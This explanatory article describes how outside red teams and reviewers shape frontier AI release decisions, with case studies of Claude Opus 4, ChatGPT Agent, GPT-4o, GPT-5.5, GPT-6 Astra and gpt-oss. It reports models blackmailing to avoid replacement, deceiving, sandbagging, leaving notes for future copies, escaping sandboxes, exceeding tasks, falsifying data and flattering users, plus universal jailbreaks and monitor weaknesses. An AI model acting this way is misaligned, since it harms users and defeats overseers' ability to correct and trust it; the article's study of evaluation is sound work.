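# How external red teams and third-party reviewers affect frontier AI release decisions

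## What does an outside reviewer do before a frontier model is released?

The companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one before they release it. For their strongest models they also bring in outsiders, who may be government scientists, staff of small research nonprofits, virologists, security specialists or consultants. Some try to make the model misbehave. Others measure what it can do, or look for gaps in the company's argument that it is safe. The company considers their findings when it decides whether to release the model, release it with limits, delay it or withhold it.

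*Frontier AI regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, used the term "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. California and the European Union have since written related definitions into law, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that meet either definition.

An evaluation is a structured test of a frontier model. Evaluators typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure ability, for example in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned, and a few examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model. Outsiders often test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at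 some point in its training, so the public may receive a somewhat different model.

An external red team is a group of outsiders whom the developer has asked to attack a model or its safeguards and try to make them fail. "Third-party reviewer" is a broader term for any person or organization outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims, whether or not they attack anything.

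Most of what the public learns about this work comes from the system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, the model's ability to speed up AI research, OpenAI's internal use of the model, and its safeguards. System cards can include unfavourable results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The stronger model also showed more evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, which may change how a model behaves during one.

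### Who the reviewers are

Two government bodies regularly test frontier models. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A small group of specialist organisations works alongside them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. SecureBio tests knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon, and Transluce studies model behaviour and the quality of evaluations. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, gave NPR an estimate of a few dozen organisations in the field worldwide. Developers also recruit individual subject experts and academics.

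Consulting firms are newer to this work. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers working inside the developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that their access can include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assignment.

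### The jobs a reviewer may have

Two reviewers of the same model may do quite different work, so a clean result from one can be weak evidence on the question the other was investigating. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the fullest classification in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sorts the work by function. Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests and conclusions. Robustness means examining the same safety claims by different methods. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or extra staff. The table lists the forms these functions take and a limit of each.

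| Job | What the reviewer does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: replication | Runs the developer's key tests again | Needs a near-identical model, and sometimes infrastructure that the developer cannot share |
| Confirmation: methodology review | Asks whether the tests measure the danger they claim to measure | Cannot catch errors that appear only when a test runs |
| Confirmation: holistic review | Follows the argument from test results to the conclusion that the model is safe | Depends on documents, which may differ from how safeguards work in practice |
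| Robustness: open-ended assessment | Applies the reviewer's own methods | Quality varies between reviewers |
| Robustness: adversarial testing | Attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would | Even expert teams miss attacks that surface after release |
| Supplementation | Designs specialised tests or adds capacity | Does less to check the developer's claims |

Methodology review is perhaps the least familiar of these. Suppose a developer tests hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. A reviewer might ask whether success shows that the model can carry out real attacks or only that it is good at puzzles. In a holistic review, the faults reviewers find are typically errors in reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's examples include treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, and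 assuming without support that attackers are less capable than they are.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a similar division of outside work into independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing. In an independent evaluation, an outside laboratory uses its own methods to test for a particular risk. Before the release of GPT-5, such laboratories examined how long the model could work autonomously, whether it schemed or deceived, and how well it could plan laboratory experiments and conduct cyberattacks.

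OpenAI used methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download and alter. Its staff trained the model further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with reviewers over several weeks and changed the final training procedure in response to their comments.

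Expert probing relies on specialists' judgement. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, however harmful. The experts worked through biological scenarios they had devised and scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming because the experts were judging what the model could contribute and had no safeguards to defeat.

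Reviewers doing the same job can take different stances. An adversarial reviewer looks for reasons against release, an agreeable one tries to confirm the developer's view, and a neutral one reports the evidence without leaning either way. A reviewer's stance is separate from the method used. The Frontier Model Forum writes of the "adversarial mindset" of testers who search for ways to break safeguards, but a tester can attack a safeguard as hard as possible and still report neutrally on how well it held. Similarly, a reviewer assigned to confirm the developer's findings doesn't have to agree with them, since repeating the developer's tests may produce different results.

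### From training to release

During training, the developer saves checkpoints and its staff start to test them, usually in two rounds. They first test whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, for instance whether it could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards and tests whether they reduce the risk enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI committed not to deploy a model at the High level until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model at the Critical level also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

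Employees often use a model in their daily work before the public can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an account of the company's procedures from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model stays in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, with no live internet access. During internal deployment, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI tests the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before letting it out of the sandbox. What the company learns from employees' use then informs the release decision.

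Outside testers have traditionally worked on checkpoints from shortly before release. OpenAI includes third-party tests among the steps before external deployment of its most capable models. Testers may receive a version with fewer safeguards so that they can measure the model's underlying capabilities. Some have also had access to its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. OpenAI says this access helped assessors identify cases of scheming, or of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The answers alone might not have revealed these cases.

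Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle in which developers test a model, fix what they find and test again before deciding whether to release it. An outside reviewer who joins early can take part in several rounds. If the reviewer joins in the last week, there may be time only to report a problem, and the developer may have little time to act on it.

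Reviews tied to a release miss some risks. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. This happened in July 2026, when models in an internal OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a release review would never have examined it. OpenAI's embedded assessments cover this earlier period. METR, for example, will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment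 in early 2027, which would include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions.

### Who decides

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* set out in April 2025 how the company decides whether to deploy a model after testing. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads both, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The November account also describes the panel and the board committee, but in looser terms, stating that the panel "may" review the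 company's determinations.

That account also lists safety cases among OpenAI's new processes. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, and the nuclear and aviation industries have long relied on them. At OpenAI, they are still largely a goal. As recently as September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

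Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more explicit about who makes the final decision. The company periodically publishes a risk report, a written argument about how much risk its models pose. Internal experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the company will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must also approve when Anthropic's case depends heavily on comparing its own contribution to risk with that of other developers.

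The policy also provides for a formal external review, but the reviewers' verdict can arrive after the two executives have made up their minds. The board and the trust receive the risk report once the executives have approved it. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the trust conduct theirs. The reviewers have no vote in the decision, though Anthropic wants their judgements to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees.

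Most outside reviewers only advise, and the developer decides whether to release the model, except where a government has the power to hold a release back. NPR found no law that requires third-party evaluation, though the EU's AI Act recommends it for large developers. The developer also has this authority when it decides against a release. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for the choice but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it.

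### What a review can change

An outside review can lead the developer to stop or delay a release, which is the most visible result and the most expensive for the company. The developer may also fix the problem and go ahead. With GPT-6.2, for instance, OpenAI adjusted which requests the models answer and which they refuse, after it saw that the models had become easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

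The developer may also attach conditions, such as closer monitoring or limits on who can use the model. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI offers stronger cybersecurity and life-science capabilities only to defenders and researchers it has vetted. Such conditions let a company sell a capability it considers too dangerous for general use.

Finally, a review may change only the written record. The developer adds the finding to the system card, or the reviewer publishes it separately, and the model comes out on the planned date with the planned safeguards. Publishing a problem does less than fixing it, but it has some value because customers, governments and later reviewers can act on what they read. A reassuring report usually also adds to the evidence without changing the release plan.

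It is often hard to tell from outside whether a company made a change because of its reviewers or would have made it anyway. Developers can make this easier to judge, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss when it recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

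## What happened when testers found a problem with a model?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, included an outside reviewer's advice not to deploy an earlier version of the model. Both the reviewer's summary and the company's reply are public, so the case shows fairly directly what effect a negative verdict can have. Two other cases from the same year are useful comparisons: government testers found specific faults in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o although some of its own staff had doubts about it.

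### Claude Opus 4

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company hired Apollo Research because its own tests might have blind spots. Apollo received an early checkpoint and tested how willing and able it was to commit sabotage. In most of the tests, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Apollo then checked whether the model would deceive or scheme in an invented situation.

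The checkpoint used strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before. It was much more prone to scheming, and it sometimes kept up a deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading malicious programs, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. It could also deliberately underperform when it found out a high score would lead to its withdrawal. Apollo found it less capable than two earlier Claude models of sabotaging other AI systems.

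Apollo advised against deploying the checkpoint "either internally or externally" because it deceived at such high rates where deception was useful. The sabotage attempts would probably have failed in practice, and Apollo judged the model not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm in the runs where it schemed. A company concerned only about catastrophes could therefore have accepted all of Apollo's findings and still released the model.

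Anthropic replied that its staff had seen much the same behaviour in that checkpoint. In one of the company's own tests, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic left the model only two options, to accept its replacement or to resort to blackmail. Even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing the model's values, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs.

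Anthropic said most of Apollo's results arose because the early checkpoint was far too ready to obey harmful system prompts, a fault the company had not yet corrected. Anthropic also objected that the tests were artificial. They featured companies with names like "SocialMedia Co.", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant, so they were weak evidence of how often the model would deceive in real use. But Anthropic conceded that the increase over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was "highly concerning".

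Anthropic had good evidence for the fault it blamed. When a system prompt told early versions of the model to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, they placed simulated orders for fentanyl and stolen identities and searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out of training the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Restoring the data was not enough, and Anthropic had to make several different changes to the training. Afterwards the model very rarely obeyed such instructions. In a test with prompts for selling sham medical products, early versions had complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as previous Claude models.

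Anthropic also reported in the card that no checkpoint showed significant signs of systematic deception or hidden goals. Anthropic and Apollo were largely testing for different things, although their findings seem to contradict each other. Apollo mostly gave the model a goal and measured what it would do to reach it, whereas Anthropic looked for goals that the model had acquired by itself and was concealing. A model could do badly on Apollo's tests without concealing any such goal.

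The weak point in Anthropic's reply is that nobody ran Apollo's tests on the final model. Anthropic acknowledged this but cited its own automated audits as evidence that the problem was solved. In these audits, an AI agent puts the model through many simulated conversations, and the final version behaved about as well in similar scenarios as other models already in use. This is real evidence, but repeating Apollo's tests would have been better, because Anthropic had said that obedience explained Apollo's results "largely but not entirely", and only a second round could have measured the rest. Reviewers with limited time can also miss subtler faults because they are busy documenting an obvious one.

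At least one related problem was still largely present at release. If the model believed it had already begun to escape from Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic regarded this as another form of excessive obedience, since the model was deferring to what it took to be an earlier copy of itself. The company had added training against this behaviour only very late. It did not consider the behaviour an immediate threat, because the model rarely started an escape attempt and the company trusted its security to stop one.

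Anthropic fixed the main problem, released the model and published Apollo's criticism, which covers two of the four effects a review can have. It is hard to credit Apollo with the fix, because Anthropic said that it had made similar observations itself, and it found the missing dataset through its own investigation. Anthropic did not say who saw the problem first, or whether Apollo's report made the repair more urgent. On the published evidence, Apollo mostly confirmed what the company already knew. Apollo also compared the model with other frontier models it had tested, and gave the public a blunt second opinion that Anthropic might not have written about its own model.

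Anthropic did attach extra conditions to the release of Claude Opus 4, but for a reason other than Apollo's findings. It released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards and security controls aimed mainly at biological weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, though it hadn't established that it was. Several external red-teaming partners contributed to that conclusion by reporting that the model performed in a qualitatively different way from any they had tested before. Their impression was much less specific than Apollo's findings, but it may have had more influence on the terms of release, because Anthropic's policy already specified what to do when the company was unsure about biological risk.

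### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. It can browse the web, run code and act on a user's behalf, so a flaw could expose the user's accounts as well as produce a harmful answer. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability in biology, but treated it as if it did as a precaution. Outside testers therefore examined both security and biological safeguards, and most of the problems they found were specific enough to fix.

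The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards for universal attacks, which are single methods that defeat a model's protections across a range of harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the institute found seven over four rounds of testing. It started on an older model with earlier safeguards, but all seven attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched them all and planned to send the updated system back for more testing.

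OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and the institute would attack again. This work began in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly once a week. OpenAI gave the institute help that a criminal would not have, including its internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous content. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

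The institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in all. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering or its policy enforcement, and to others by retraining the classifiers that detect harmful content. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards as a whole substantially stronger. It could still find universal attacks, but they required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings during development, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned real attackers before they finished.

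Other outsiders tested the same safeguards before launch. OpenAI recruited 16 experienced red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They sent in 179 submissions, of which they considered 110 unsafe and flagged 69 for a second look, sometimes because the model had been too cautious. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk threshold. Before release, the company either patched the problem or decided after manual review that its rules allowed the content, so OpenAI itself determined which of the 16 counted as failures.

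FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of defence but not all. It concluded that ChatGPT Agent resisted biological attacks better than comparable models it had tested. OpenAI also acknowledged a weakness in the design, which can't be patched the way a single attack can. The safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, and if that monitoring failed there might be little behind it.

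OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to learn how the product worked, but CAISI did its security testing on the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. At first its team thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. Further work showed that a skilled attacker could get around those protections, and CAISI's demonstration succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

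The UK institute's first findings led OpenAI to repair the safeguards and then go ahead with the launch. CAISI's findings came too late to affect the release decision, but the resulting fix protected anyone who used the product afterward. CAISI's work also shows why a reviewer may need to persist, since a report written after its first analysis would have described two flaws as harmless.

The changes are much easier to attribute here than with Claude Opus 4, because OpenAI credits the testers with particular discoveries. However, most of the account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in describing the partnership as a success. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, partly confirmed the account in a short statement, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). NIST attributed concrete security improvements at both companies to CAISI's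 research and evaluations, but referred readers to the companies' own posts for the details.

### GPT-4o

The testers who had doubts about GPT-4o were OpenAI staff. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls them "internal experts", experienced model designers who spend time talking to each new version before launch and check whether it behaves as the company wants. The account mentions no outside tester of this update, and OpenAI used external red teaming only for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. The case is therefore evidence about how a company weighs its own testers' impressions against its numbers. OpenAI might have given an outsider's impression more or less weight.

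OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it favoured pleasing answers over honest or sensible ones. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this could endanger users who were emotionally dependent on the model or had mental health problems.

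Before the launch, most of the evidence looked good. The update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets and in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some of the expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about changes in tone and style, and they had not identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

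OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective warnings were reason enough to withhold an update with good results. It chose to launch, mainly because the users who had tried the model liked it. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said that launching had been "the wrong call".

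On the day OpenAI published its account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the testers' judgement. That is fair with hindsight, but the testers' complaint was vague, and a company that halted a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. The stronger criticism is that the A/B tests were very unlikely to catch this fault. Among other changes, the update trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests then measured, in effect, whether users liked the result. A model that had learned to please people would tend to pass, whereas the expert testers were judging it by a different standard.

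The testers' doubts did not lead OpenAI to delay the update, repair it or limit who could use it before launch, and OpenAI admitted that even its release notes had said too little about the changes. The experience of ordinary users led OpenAI to withdraw the update. Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It also promised to block launches on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good.

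### Releases in 2026

The clearest 2026 case of a developer changing a release after an outside finding is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched in April. In the UK institute's tests, it was the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an issue of a weekly AI newsletter. It could also complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI still wanted to offer the model to the public. It planned to block dangerous requests from ordinary users and reserve the most sensitive capabilities for people it had vetted, a plan that depended heavily on the blocking working.

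The UK institute found a universal way past the model's safeguards in six hours. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the method worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute tried to check the final version, but a configuration problem prevented it. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity attacks.

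As with Claude Opus 4, the reviewer that found the problem did not get to confirm the fix. OpenAI had somewhat better evidence than Anthropic, since other outsiders had tested the final safeguards. But OpenAI had organised those tests and reported their results itself, and Transformer argued that the public had only the company's word for the model's safety. The newsletter accepted that GPT-5.5's new safeguards might be sound and that monitoring and account bans gave further protection. It objected that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the institute, and that no company should make such a decision alone.

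The more companies search for flaws in their own safeguards, the harder it is to tell what outsiders contribute. OpenAI reported testing GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. External testers took part, but OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal attacks.

In September 2026, OpenAI published unfavourable outside findings about GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway. The UK institute had given it simulated hacking exercises and checked whether it stayed within the assignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it went outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by using fake identities to get malicious code accepted into other people's software projects. There was no real harm, because other AI models simulated all its actions. In those runs, the institute had not told the model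 whether the internet was off limits. When the institute made the restriction more explicit, the number fell to 2 in 500.

It is unclear how serious this result is. The model often raised the possibility that its environment was simulated, and sometimes gave correct reasons for this. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly identified them as fake, the test reveals little about how it would behave in real use. The institute was not ready to assume that, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then exceeded their instructions.

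Apollo found low rates of misbehavior in the same model. In one task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo believed that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because it had only three days for its tests and the model often remarked in its reasoning that someone was evaluating it.

OpenAI was confident enough to release GPT-6 Astra because its own evaluations showed that the model respected security and safety restrictions better than its predecessor. The launch included a new system that monitors the model for misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI attributed this addition to lessons from using the model internally. The visible effect of the outside alignment findings was on the written record.

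A few weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which is the strongest effect that testing can have. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. Several academics welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, though Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight of such decisions.

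### Faults to fix and judgements to weigh

In these cases developers acted most readily on failures they could reproduce. Once a reviewer has demonstrated an attack, the company's staff can change the safeguard and run the attack again to check the repair. They can also reuse the attack later. OpenAI used the UK institute's universal attacks to measure and improve its monitoring, and before releasing GPT-6 Astra it checked that attacks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked. A repair usually costs much less than cancelling a launch, and a company would find it hard to justify leaving a vulnerability open when someone has just demonstrated it.

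Testers may also advise a company not to deploy a model. The company can't rerun that advice like a test to check whether the problem is fixed, so it weighs the advice against its other evidence and may decide that the other evidence is stronger. Sometimes that decision will be right. Apollo's advice concerned an early checkpoint with a serious fault that Anthropic later corrected, and it would have been odd to cancel the final model because of the early one. But OpenAI used the same discretion when it set aside its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

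Many findings involve both a measurement and a judgment about whether the failure matters. Apollo based its verdict on Claude Opus 4 on tests that somebody could have rerun on the final model, and the argument would then have been about a number. Even a precise number, such as the UK institute's 60 runs out of 499, may not settle the disagreement, because the developer and reviewer also have to agree that the failure would matter outside the test.

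Fixing a demonstrated failure does not always solve the underlying problem. Commenting on GPT-6.1 Astra, Barez told the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault does not necessarily remove the cause. After OpenAI made seven patches to ChatGPT Agent, the seven attacks they addressed no longer worked. Nine months later the same institute found a new universal attack on GPT-5.5 in six hours, although this one targeted safeguards against hacking rather than biology safeguards.

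A general judgement can affect a release if the company has decided in advance what to do when it is unsure. Anthropic applied stricter biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof of danger, because its policy called for them once the company could no longer rule the danger out. OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT Agent. No such rule covered a model that merely felt wrong to experienced testers until OpenAI made its promise after GPT-4o. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits that promise, but the model had also scored poorly on alignment tests, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would stop a release on its testers' judgement alone.

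## Can a reviewer check the company's own argument that a model is safe?

Apollo Research, CAISI and the UK institute tested models directly. A reviewer can also check the developer's argument that a model is safe, often without running the model. Even if every claim in the argument is true, its conclusion about the risk may not follow.

Most of the public evidence about such reviews comes from METR. It reviewed an experiment that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, and between October 2025 and May 2026 it published three reviews of Anthropic's arguments about risk. OpenAI asked for comments while it could still change the experiment, but Anthropic's models were already public when METR reviewed the arguments about them.

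### OpenAI's worst-case estimate for gpt-oss

A developer can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might. The company first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, then trained one version on web browsing and material from biology experts, and another on hacking exercises. Neither version reached the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, according to its model card for the release.

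OpenAI reasoned that if its own staff could not make the model dangerous enough with the company's best training tools, a malicious outsider probably couldn't either. This holds only if the staff tried hard enough and the tests would have detected success. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to examine the method. It gave them a draft of its research paper, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session with the researchers. They also received transcripts of tests on an earlier model, o4-mini, which OpenAI had retrained in the same way.

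The terms of the review were narrow. METR later explained that OpenAI wanted recommendations relevant to catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days, so even a serious flaw was out of scope if it would take longer to fix. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the company had assumed, or a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and then published the new weights.

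METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had come close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so METR thought a model's classification might depend on that test. METR asked OpenAI to check that the test was robust and to train the attacking version on material more like it.

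OpenAI did both. It switched to a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because the earlier one had overstated models' scores, and retested all the models. It added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to the training data. It also created a second troubleshooting test from 52 protocols that scientists with doctorates had used in their own laboratories, so that the model could not have seen the answers online. All the models scored below the expert baselines on both tests.

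OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, apparently because METR considered one of the nine only partly done. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out the model's full abilities but only two of its six suggestions for further tests. OpenAI received 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and acted on 11.

OpenAI also explained why it had rejected three recommendations that reviewers had labelled urgent:

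- One reviewer's recommendation was to let the model make several attempts at every task and keep the best one. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from repeating it everywhere.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test supplied the same information, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
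- The third was to compare gpt-oss with closed models while counting each refusal by a closed model as a failure. OpenAI expected to learn little from this, because its closed models had rarely refused the harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones.

The first refusal is the most debatable, since the experiment was meant to find the upper limit of what an attacker could get out of the model.

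Afterwards METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent recommendations. The sixth was to state clearly what would make a model count as High. OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or its reasoning. METR could therefore judge how well OpenAI had measured the model, but it could do little to check the last step of OpenAI's argument, that the measurements fell below the threshold for High.

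METR's recommendations reached OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group before the release. They led to a more reliable estimate of the danger, although there is no public sign that they changed the decision to release.

### Anthropic's sabotage reports

In 2025, Anthropic submitted a whole safety argument for review, as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considers whether models the company had already deployed might contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against its wishes. For example, a model might leave hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or corrupt those models' training data. The report concludes that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

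Anthropic's safety argument for Claude Opus 4 rested on three claims: that the model was unreliable at long and complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic sent METR a draft on 20 August 2025, and both organisations then revised their documents until late October.

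METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that METR staff read the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own staff, and samples of data from earlier alignment tests. They also had permission to ask Apollo what it had observed in the early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.

METR then gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to compare the two accounts. It completed only one interview before finishing the review and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a limited check, and METR could not directly verify some of Anthropic's figures, including estimates of how much computing power had gone into successive models. The review still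 depended heavily on Anthropic knowing the answers and giving them honestly.

The checklist showed that Anthropic did not know the answer to one of its questions. Anthropic relied partly on monitoring the model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model during training for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out and misbehave anyway. METR therefore asked how much of this pressure there had been in training. Anthropic first answered that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

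This is the clearest benefit in any of METR's reviews. The error concerned the model's training history, and a tester with only the finished model would have had great difficulty finding it. A clean chain of thought might even have made the tester more confident.

Other problems were errors of reasoning. Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that the two had little to do with each other, since a model can be easy to trick and still be highly capable.

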